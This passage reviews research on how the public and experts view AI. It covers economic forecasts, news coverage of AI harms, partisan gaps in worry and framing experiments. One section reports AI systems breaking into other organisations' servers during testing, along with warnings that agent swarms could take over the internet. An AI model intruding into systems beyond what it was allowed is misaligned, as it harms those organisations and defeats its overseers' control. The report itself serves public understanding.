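When researchers asked for economic forecasts instead of opinions, most of the difference between experts and the public disappeared. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants forecast the US economy both in general and assuming rapid AI progress by 2030.

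| Median forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049, with rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Labour force participation, 2050, with rapid AI progress | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

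Economists expected labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62.6% at the start of 2025, partly because the population is ageing. The public expected a slightly smaller fall. The public also gave rapid AI progress a higher probability, 18.1% on average compared with 14.0% among economists. Neither result fits the common view that the public expects less capable AI and more job losses than experts do.

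The measure of employment explains part of this. Someone who loses a job and keeps looking for another remains in the labour force, so a person could expect mass unemployment and still forecast little fall in participation. Economists are also a different comparison group from Pew's AI experts.

The procedure may matter even more. All participants saw background information and historical data, which gave them a similar starting point. The survey took eight hours on average, and 401 of the 1,395 members of the public invited through an opt-in platform finished it. Their forecasts may show what unusually patient people think after studying the subject, which most Americans have never done.

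Economists and the public agreed on the forecasts but not on what the government should do. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, but only 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% a government job guarantee. The public supported both targeted measures, such as retraining, and broader ones, such as a basic income and a job guarantee.

The differences between groups were also small compared with the differences within each group. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and less about how soon it would arrive. Two people can therefore expect equally powerful AI and still make very different forecasts about jobs.

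Experts and the public can also disagree about policy when their interests differ. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. Training AI on copyrighted work without the owner's consent was acceptable to 31% of practitioners and 4% of the public. The sample was small and recruited partly through social media, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap is large. Practitioners may gain from easier access to data, while many members of the public do work that AI could copy.

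### Does the public know what experts think?

The public can follow experts only if people know, at least roughly, what experts believe. Few studies have tested whether they do. One that did covered an unusual subject, whether AI systems could have subjective experience, meaning they could feel or perceive things from their own point of view.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative group of 825 US adults in May 2024. The median researcher put the chance that AI with subjective experience already existed at 1%, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%. Overall, the two groups' forecasts of timing didn't differ significantly, though the public gave a higher chance that such AI would never exist (25% against 10%).

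Participants also guessed the median forecasts of their own group and the other group. Both groups tended to guess earlier dates than the actual forecasts. Each was accurate only about its own group, and only when the question named a probability and asked for the year.

The public's forecasts were therefore close to the researchers', even though the public misjudged what researchers believed. People were not simply copying what they thought experts believed, because that would have led them to name earlier dates. But few people had strong opinions or much information about AI subjective experience in 2024, and the result may not apply to forecasts about jobs or extinction.

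Here too, the public and researchers made similar forecasts but differed on policy. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, compared with 17% of researchers. Two-thirds of the public wanted immediate government regulation, compared with 41% of researchers. Dreksler and colleagues found more agreement on the general principle of caution, as 85% of the public and 68% of researchers wanted developers to introduce safeguards now.

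### Level, ranking, spread and change

How well the public tracks experts depends on which of the four senses of tracking is used.

| Sense | How closely the public tracks experts |
|---|---|
| Level | Closely on bias and regulation, poorly on jobs and AI's overall effect |
| Ranking | Fairly closely, except that the public puts job losses higher |
| Spread | The public is somewhat more divided, but there is little evidence on confidence |
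| Change | Weakly over nine months |

Pew's questions about specific concerns allow a rough comparison of how experts and the public rank them. Experts were most often highly concerned about inaccurate information (70%), followed by impersonation (about two-thirds), misuse of personal data (60%), bias (55%), loss of human connection (37%) and job losses (25%). The public put the same three concerns at the top, followed by human connection (57%), job losses (56%) and bias (55%). The rank correlation is between 0.60 and 0.83, depending on how the public ordered its top three. The public's last three are within two points of each other, so their order could easily be chance. The clear difference is that job losses fall 30 points behind bias among experts but not among the public.

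One measure of spread is the chance that two randomly chosen people would give the same answer about AI's effect on the country. With Pew's four answers (positive, negative, equally both, not sure), the chance is about 39% for two experts and 29% for two members of the public. Leaving out people who weren't sure raises these figures to 44% and 36%. The public is therefore more divided than the experts, and not only because more of the public is unsure.

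This doesn't show whether people are unsure or firmly disagree with each other. Murphy and colleagues find that 49% of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from each person's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between people. The closest equivalent for the public is in the subjective experience study, where the public and researchers both rated their confidence at just over 50 out of 100. On that subject, at least, the public seems as unsure as the researchers.

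The evidence on change covers only nine months. On the Technological Richter Scale, the experts' average rose about three times as much as the public's, so the gap grew from 0.68 to 0.81. The public's rise of 0.07 could be chance. If people follow experts with a delay of a year or two, later waves of LEAP should show the public catching up. Asking the experts Pew's question about jobs again could provide a second test, because the public has become more pessimistic about jobs since 2024.

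## Does public concern rise and fall with news coverage?

Public concern follows news coverage only loosely. Americans became more negative about AI in 2025 and early 2026, months before warnings about rogue AI agents filled the news in September 2026. When Quinnipiac repeated one of its questions after those warnings, the answers had barely changed since March. Fear that AI will end humanity has grown since 2023 among liberals but not conservatives.

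### Which harms the news covers

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analysed English-language articles published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to find 16,312 articles that reported at least one harm from AI and to sort the harms into categories. An article could fall into several categories.

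| Harm | Share of articles that report any harm |
|---|---|
| Economic, such as job losses | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation, especially in politics | 18.5% |
| Cognitive, such as relying on AI too much | 14.2% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual images made without consent | 8.3% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk therefore appeared in about 1,200 articles, less than 3% of the 42,853 AI articles the team downloaded. Most of the dangers in these articles are fairly ordinary, although many of the scholars Chubb and colleagues interviewed in 2020 felt that the media present AI as a menace.

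The main categories ranked in a similar order around the world. Existential risk appeared most often in Europe and the Middle East, in about 9% of articles, and least often in Africa. Political leaning made a modest difference. Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-wing outlets (9.1% of articles versus 6.8%) and environmental harm less often (0.7% versus 2.4%). Left-wing outlets in Europe paid particular attention to legal and rights-related harms, which include bias and privacy, and mentioned them in 52.1% of their articles.

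These figures are approximate. Paywalls and dead links kept the team from downloading about three-quarters of the articles it had selected, so paywalled newspapers are probably under-represented. In a test on 1,060 harms that people had already sorted, GPT-4o put 14.6% into a clearly wrong category. The data also end two years before the September warnings.

### Does the public rank harms in the same order?

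Pew's August 2024 survey, from the same period, covers four harms that roughly match these categories. The largest shares of the public were highly concerned about inaccurate information and misuse of personal data, followed by job losses and then bias. In the news, the order was job losses, deception, privacy and bias. The rank correlation between public concern and news coverage is 0.2 or 0.4, depending on which of the public's top two came first. The correlation between the concerns of the public and those of Pew's AI experts is 0.6 or 0.8.

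The public's ranking of the four items was closer to the experts' ranking than to the ranking in the news, mainly because job losses came first in the news but last among experts. Four items are too few to prove much, and the news sample was international while the public was American.

More recent polls also show that people worry about privacy more than the amount of coverage would suggest. In a Fox News poll that Balara (2026) describes, 63% of US voters thought AI mostly hurts privacy, while 56% thought it mostly hurts job creation. The ONS (2026), Britain's statistics office, asked adults in June how AI could make their own lives worse. The most common answer was difficulty telling whether news is fake (81%), followed by use of personal data without consent (77%) and cybercrime (63%). Most people have dealt with scams or unwanted calls, so they know that personal data can be misused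 even if they haven't read about it in the news.

Fear of extinction was also common despite the limited coverage. When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 American adults in November 2023 about the possibility that AI will end the human race, 43% gave one of the two most concerned answers. A single memorable story may be enough to make someone worry, so the number of articles may be a poor measure of the media's influence.

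Agenda-setting theory concerns how important people think an issue is, and few voters ranked AI highly in early summer 2026. In a May and June survey of 3,008 voters by the magazine The Argument, about a quarter thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. Asking voters to rank issues again after September would test agenda-setting more directly than asking how worried they are.

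### What happened in September 2026

The incidents came before the warnings. According to AP's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI system had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August.

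In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post on X had more than 100 million views within days. On 12 September, Dario Amodei said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. The same weekend, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for slower development. Coxon appeared widely on television, and Axios, in *The AI twilight zone* (2026), described mainstream media as "lit up" with horror stories about AI. By 28 September, ABC News had asked in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) what the companies stood to gain from their warnings.

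September is a useful test because attention grew much more than the evidence did. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with earlier resignations. Jan Leike's similar message on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had prepared the audience, and that an availability cascade may have followed. In such a cascade, which can spread true claims as easily as false ones, a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, even without new evidence.

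However, anyone who grew more worried in September could have been reacting to the warnings or to the events reported alongside them. Coxon pointed to the Hugging Face break-in, so many people may have first learned of that real event through the warnings. AP also reports that, in the same week as the resignation, Anthropic disclosed it had blocked people from using its models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

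### Before and after the warnings

The clearest comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked Americans twice whether AI would do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm was 55% in March and 53% in September, and the share expecting more good was 34% both times. If the September sample was about as large as March's 1,397, sampling error on the difference is around four points, so the true change in the share expecting more harm could be anything from a fall of about six points to a rise of about two.

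Most of the measured increase in pessimism came earlier. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that Quinnipiac's March figure of 55% was already 11 points higher than in April 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on its May survey with Bentley University, found a similar increase. A Rutgers University survey, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), found that anger had also grown by August.

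| Question to American adults | Earlier | Later, but before the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Expect more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 |
| Think AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31%, 2025 | 39%, May 2026 |
| Expect fewer jobs within 10 years (Gallup) | 73%, 2025 | 79%, May 2026 |
| Angry about AI (Rutgers) | 19%, late 2024 | 30%, August 2026 |

In Gallup's surveys, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% by 2025, then rose again. Allaham and colleagues cite several studies that found a sharp increase in AI coverage in recent years. If more coverage always meant more concern, the fall would be hard to explain.

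YouGov's reports from September give a different impression. In Britain, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its findings to that week's series of warnings. In the United States, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) presented an Economist/YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that since 2023, the share of liberals concerned about this has risen from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45% to 44%.

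These results are compatible with Quinnipiac's for two reasons. Quinnipiac asked about daily life, and someone who finds a chatbot useful at work can still fear what a more powerful system might do in 2030. The periods also differ. The rise among liberals took nearly three years, so much of it may have happened before anyone had heard of Coxon.

People can also become more worried without changing their view on whether AI will do more harm than good. Suppose 55 of 100 people expect more harm, and 20 of those 55 are very worried. After a month of frightening news, another 15 of the 55 become very worried. The share who are very worried rises from 20% to 35%, but the share expecting more harm stays at 55%. Quinnipiac's question would not detect this change, but a question about how serious the risks are would.

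A large rise in one group can look small in the whole population. If liberals are about 30% of adults, a 19-point rise among them adds less than six points to the national figure. Members of YouGov's opt-in online panel may also have seen more of the arguments on social media than the people Quinnipiac reached by telephone.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted development to slow down but not stop. The fear was widespread just after the warnings, but a single poll can't show whether they caused it. There are several polls on the pace of development, though from different pollsters. In Economist/YouGov polls, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was 71% in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026),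 and 63% in late July, according to YouGov (2026). AP-NORC found 64% in late September. That is lower than in May but about the same as in July, so whether concern seems to have fallen depends on which month is used for comparison.

In Britain, worry was already high before the warnings. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of adults were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, 29% of them very concerned. Ipsos' *Britain's tech anxiety reaches record levels as public scepticism grows* (2026) appeared at about the same time as the warnings, so its interviews almost certainly took place earlier.

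An earlier wave of warnings also seems to have had no lasting effect on the American public. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's best-known researchers, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. YouGov had found 46% of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race that spring, and it found 43% in November. Concern may have jumped and then faded between the two polls, which were too far apart to show it.

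### How the party gap developed

Democrats used to be less worried about AI than Republicans. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Among Republicans, it fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, which brought the parties level. By June 2026, Pew found Democrats more concerned than Republicans. The national figure hardly changed after 2023, partly because these shifts offset each other.

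Other surveys fit this timing. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a research group, measured Americans' worry about 16 possible problems with AI and found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. Gaps appear in three YouGov polls from 2026:

| Question | Month | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | March | 46% | 37% |
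| AI is advancing too quickly | July | 68% | 56% |
| The risks of AI are very serious | September | 53% | 29% |

The gap between the parties grows from 9 to 12 to 24 points, but the questions differ, and the September figure counts only people with the strongest view. That question may divide the parties more than a milder one would have in the same week, so the table doesn't show that the warnings doubled the gap.

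These gaps are hard to attribute to political leaders, who haven't taken sides very clearly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, was working on a bill to pause AI development. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both moved to restrict data centres over the summer. The signals were easier to tell apart further from the centre of each party. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, called for a pause on AI models and data centres (Common Dreams, 2026), while The Daily Wire (2026), a conservative outlet, called the reaction "hysteria". In March, voters didn't trust either party to handle AI, according to *Majority of voters say risks of AI outweigh the benefits* (Smith, 2026).

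Who issues a warning may matter more than what party leaders say. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that liberals, but not conservatives, were fairly convinced by the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Two of these men issued warnings in September, so one would expect liberals to react more, even if no politician had said anything.

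A change of government is another possible cause. In late 2024, when a Democrat was president, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told Rutgers they were confident in AI to act in the public interest, and attitudes have since shifted along party lines. Some Democrats may have come to view AI more negatively because they associate it with the Trump administration.

The amount of coverage in partisan media doesn't explain the gap well. Right-wing outlets gave existential risk more space than left-wing ones between 2022 and 2024, yet conservatives' fear of extinction stayed flat while liberals' rose. Coverage may have changed since then, and an outlet can mention a danger often to mock it.

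### Incidents, personal use and the labour market

The break-ins in July and August could have frightened people regardless of how journalists presented them. But Quinnipiac found no rise in the expectation of harm between March and September, a period that included both the break-ins and the warnings. Either the break-ins and warnings had little effect on that expectation, or something else lowered it by about as much as they raised it.

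People who don't use AI are more pessimistic about it, which suggests that Americans' growing use of AI has not put them off. In a March 2026 poll, YouGov (2026) found that 62% of people who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 47% of all adults. If using AI made people that much more positive, its spread should have improved public opinion, so something else must have worsened opinion by more. More likely, people who already liked AI were the first to try it. Rutgers found worry almost as common among daily users (48%) as among all adults (50%).

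People who use AI may also fear different things from people who don't. In YouGov's spring 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Using AI may not be the cause of this difference, because frequent users at that time were early adopters, who probably also read more about AI.

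The labour market is a more likely explanation for the rise before September. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, and the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%, the largest increase of any age group. In Britain, the Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* found that 54% of adults were worried about employment, up 13 points in a year, while one in eight employers had made redundancies. A slow job market could make people blame AI even where it has replaced nobody. Journalists also cover layoffs heavily, so news coverage could still have contributed.

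Local effects matter as well. Lichtenberg cites three polling trackers that all found that opinion on data centres shifted in February and March 2026, from an even three-way split to majority opposition. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% of respondents worried that electricity would become more expensive. Residents can see a building site and read their own bills, but whether they blame AI for a higher bill may depend on what they have heard.

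### What data would separate coverage from events?

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) points out that surveys rarely repeat identical questions over a long period. Two YouGov surveys are exceptions. One asks working Americans whether they worry about automation of their jobs, and the other asks adults in general whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. The jobs series goes back to January 2021. Both come out only twice a year, so they could miss a scare that lasts three weeks.

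Asking the same people twice would make small changes easier to detect. For a percentage near 50%, the margin of error on a change between two surveys is roughly

1.96 × √(0.5 × (1 − r) / n)

where n is the number of people in each survey and r is the correlation between their two answers. With 1,241 people and separate samples, r is 0 and the margin is 3.9 points. If the same people answer both times and r is 0.7, it falls to 2.2 points. The Annenberg Public Policy Center has such a panel. For *AI W38 Topline* (2026), it interviewed 1,241 of the same people in February–March and June–July 2026 and broke the answers down by party and AI use. Both waves ended before September, but a third would provide the missing comparison.

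Researchers would also need to know what each person read or watched. They could then compare heavy and light consumers of AI news:

effect of coverage = (H₂ − H₁) − (L₂ − L₁)

One way to estimate the effect of news coverage is to compare how much concern changes among heavy and light news consumers. Suppose the share who are concerned rises from 60% to 70% among heavy consumers and from 50% to 54% among light ones. The estimated effect of the extra coverage is six points, because the other four would presumably have happened anyway. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the coverage, which is doubtful if heavy consumers are mostly liberals, who may have been growing more worried for other reasons.

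The most convincing study would also use changes in AI coverage caused by events unrelated to AI, such as an election that pushes technology news off the front pages. No published study of AI seems to combine such changes with repeated interviews and records of what people read. Biały and colleagues reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes, and only 3.2% of them analysed news media.

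## Do framing experiments change what people believe about AI risk?

Framing experiments do change what people believe about AI risk, but usually not by much. People who have just read an alarming text about AI tend to rate AI as more dangerous, or less beneficial, than people who haven't. The difference is typically 3% to 15% of the length of the answer scale. Researchers assign the texts at random, so real events and people's own choice of news can't explain the difference. Those alternative explanations are the main problem with comparing trends in media coverage and public concern.

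Few of these experiments isolate emphasis framing, in which a text changes how much weight people give to things they already believe. Most of the texts also include claims that would be new to many readers, such as the claim that AI could one day use as much electricity as Ireland. So the experiments are better evidence that coverage can change beliefs than that emphasis alone can.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

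Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, makes this case and compares the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. It also argues that portraying AI as all-powerful helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

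The philosopher Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied that people can care about both kinds of risk, and that regulators have to deal with both. He argued that worse possible disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities. He suggested commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone. This argument is about what people should worry about, but it doesn't show whether hearing about extinction makes them worry less about bias or misinformation.

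Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 participants recruited through Prolific. The first took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines and opening sentences about existential threats, other groups read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep style and political slant similar, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of *The New York Times*.

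Participants then rated AI's capability to cause different outcomes (Studies 1 and 3), and how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be (Studies 2 and 3). Compared with the control group, the existential headlines had these effects:

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
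| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, about three or four would pass that threshold by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5), so the researchers adjusted the p-values for the number of tests.

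In both studies that used a five-point scale, the headlines clearly raised the perceived capability of AI to cause a catastrophe. The effect on the ten-point scale was weaker, at about 3% of the scale's length compared with 6–7% on the five-point scale, and it was no longer significant after the adjustment. As with direct questions about extinction, the answer format affects the result.

The evidence for distraction is weak. Of the seven estimates for immediate harms, six are positive, and only one, an increase, is significant after adjustment. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact in Study 2, which narrowly misses significance. Study 3 had more participants and found a small rise, so the fall may have been due to chance. But half the participants in Study 2 were British and all those in Study 3 were American, so there could still be an effect only in Britain.

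Participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of both about the same, which is odd, since human extinction would be worse than misinformation. Some people may have given existential harms a lower impact rating because they didn't think those harms would happen.

Ratings are a fairly lenient test of distraction, because a person can rate both kinds of harm highly. Participants in the first two studies also had to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings. Their experiments are good evidence that headlines about extinction don't make individual readers dismiss present harms, but they can't show how those headlines affect the priorities of editors or politicians, who have to choose between topics. A newspaper that runs a front-page story about extinction has less space for one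 about biased hiring software, and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings.

### Alarming content and human-like wording

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave participants much more to read in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited Americans on Prolific between January and May 2026 and analysed the answers of 815 who passed a reading test. Of these, 97 read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms, including a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

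After reading this packet, participants viewed AI's impact on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. The results were inconclusive for beliefs about loss of human control, which one would most expect such articles to affect.

Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

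BF = P(data | views changed) / P(data | views did not change)

A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable if views changed as if they did not. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for AI's impact on society and 37 for safety testing. For job replacement, the data favoured no change by a factor of seven. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. A small shift can produce a very large Bayes factor if nearly everyone moves in the same direction.

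Hou and colleagues had no control group and compared the 97 readers only with their own earlier answers, so part of the change could come from spending half an hour thinking about AI, whatever the articles said. The stable answers on jobs are some evidence against this, since participants also answered those questions twice. The question about society was the same before and after reading, but the questions about safety testing were different, which makes that result less secure. If the later questions prompted more doubt, confidence would seem to fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

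The other 718 participants took part in the main experiment, which tested whether describing AI in human terms affects people's views. Critics worry that such language makes AI seem more capable than it is and feeds fears about it. Each participant read one of two versions of neutral articles about either chatbots or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them.

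Wording that made AI sound human had little effect. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the data favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. The study could still have missed a small effect, and years of reading such wording may do more than one session. But the alarming packet changed some opinions in that time, which suggests that what an article claims about AI matters more than whether it makes AI sound human.

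### One-sided articles

Even a mention of human extinction may have little effect if it is brief. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested one-sentence framings in a nationally representative online survey. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read no framing sentence, 59% among those who read that AI could improve lives, and 55% among those who read that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity.

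In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University tested longer texts on about 3,000 American adults from an opt-in panel. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education. A second group read an article of similar length about benefits in the same areas, and a control group read only a definition of AI. All three groups then rated AI's future impact on those four areas and on quality of life, from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive).

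The negative article lowered the average rating by 0.80, and the positive one raised it by 0.40. The negative article also lowered ratings of whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks (by 0.67) and slightly increased support for federal regulation (by 0.21). The positive article did not reduce support for regulation. People who read the negative article also trusted science less, even though the article was about only one technology.

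These effects look much larger than those of a single sentence, but the questions and scales differ, so the length of the text may not be the only reason. The experiment's design also favoured large effects. Its main questions covered the same subjects as the articles, so readers could answer from what they had just read. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so only the treated groups lost their less patient members. Each article combined several points, so the experiment can't show whether jobs, surveillance or something else changed people's minds.

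Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar pattern on a narrower subject. They surveyed 2,142 Americans through Prolific, some of whom read a short text about AI and the environment. The negative text said putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. The positive one said AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more if combined with other policies.

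Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to +100, and the control group averaged 8.5. The positive text raised the average rating by 20.5 points, and the negative text lowered it by 29.4, making it unfavourable.

The negative text also lowered people's rating of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, although it discussed only energy and climate. The positive text had no clear effect on that rating. Bad news about one aspect of AI may affect people's overall view of it more than good news does. But the two texts were not equivalent, because the negative one was about AI in general and the positive one was mostly about buildings.

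Brodeur and colleagues attributed the text to a scientist for half the readers and to a news article for the other half. The negative text lowered environmental ratings by 28.4 points when attributed to a scientist and by 30.4 when attributed to the news. On this subject, at least, readers responded much more to the claim than to its source. The experiment doesn't show how they would react to scientists and journalists who disagreed.

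Effects were smaller in an experiment on collaborative robots, which work alongside people in factories. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026), about 1,150 German adults read a mock newspaper article a few sentences long. The article was either positive or negative and concerned jobs, safety or workers' autonomy. For example, one version said that robots would reduce serious injuries by 30%, and another said that they would increase them by 30%.

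| Rating of the robots, out of 100 | After a positive article | After a negative article |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 61.4 | 55.8 |
| Benefits | 64.8 | 62.8 |
| Overall value | 60.0 | 56.8 |

The published text calls the first of these measures "risk", but the individual answers show that higher scores mean greater perceived safety. Without a neutral group, it is impossible to tell whether the positive articles reassured people, the negative ones worried them, or both. Participants easily noticed the tone of the articles and rated them very differently, yet their opinions of the robots differed by only two to six points.

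This is also one of the few experiments to examine whether framing changes how much weight people give to risks and benefits. Brauner and colleagues conclude that after a negative article, people who saw high risks gave less weight to benefits. But the confusion between risk and safety affects this analysis too. If their variable is actually safety, the people who gave less weight to benefits would be those who thought the robots were safe. The experiment therefore gives little reliable evidence about how framing affects these weights.

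Framing can affect trust as well as perceived risk. In a German experiment with 862 people, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) found that an article stressing progress increased trust in AI.

### Can messages change beliefs about bias?

Messages about bias have more potential to change beliefs than messages about jobs, because people rarely see evidence of bias in their own lives. The best test so far is FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The institute, which advises charities and campaigners on communication, ran three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants read one of 32 short messages or none, then rated statements such as "Algorithms can't be biased" and judged whether biased AI harms racial and ethnic minorities.

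The messages that worked best explained how bias gets into AI. One was that AI is only as good as its training data, so biased data lead to biased results. Another, that AI amplifies society's biases, lowered agreement that AI is unbiased by 4% compared with the control group and raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by 3.6%. The reported effects of other recommended messages were mostly between 2% and 7%, and some of these could be due to chance.

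These figures probably overstate the effect of a typical message, because FrameWorks Institute gives results only for the messages it recommends. If none of the 32 messages had any effect and researchers tested each on three outcomes, about five of the 96 comparisons would still be significant by chance at the usual threshold of 0.05 (96 × 0.05 = 4.8), and a report on only the successful messages would leave out the rest. The recommended messages share a plausible explanation of how bias arises, which makes it less likely that all of their results are due to chance. A new experiment on only those messages would test whether their effects can be repeated.

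The three experiments also date from around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Many participants would have had little experience with AI, and people who use chatbots every day may respond differently.

### Moving people to act

A message can change people's beliefs without leading them to act, or lead them to act on beliefs they already held. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied the second effect in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

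The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 screens with four messages on each, and chose the most and least compelling message every time. A simple way to score a message in this kind of test is

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

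Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues measured no beliefs and had no control group, so their results don't show that people disbelieve in existential risk or that messages about it can't persuade them. Someone may think extinction is quite likely but see no point in signing a petition about it. The scores are also relative, because every screen produces one winner and one loser, so one of the six themes would come last even if all of them would persuade most people to act. The results are compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about extinction made AI seem more dangerous.

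The test also recorded which messages people said would move them, not whether they signed or wrote anything. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about the threat to jobs but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought retraining was up to them. So the most compelling theme in the survey may not be the one that produces the most letters to Congress.

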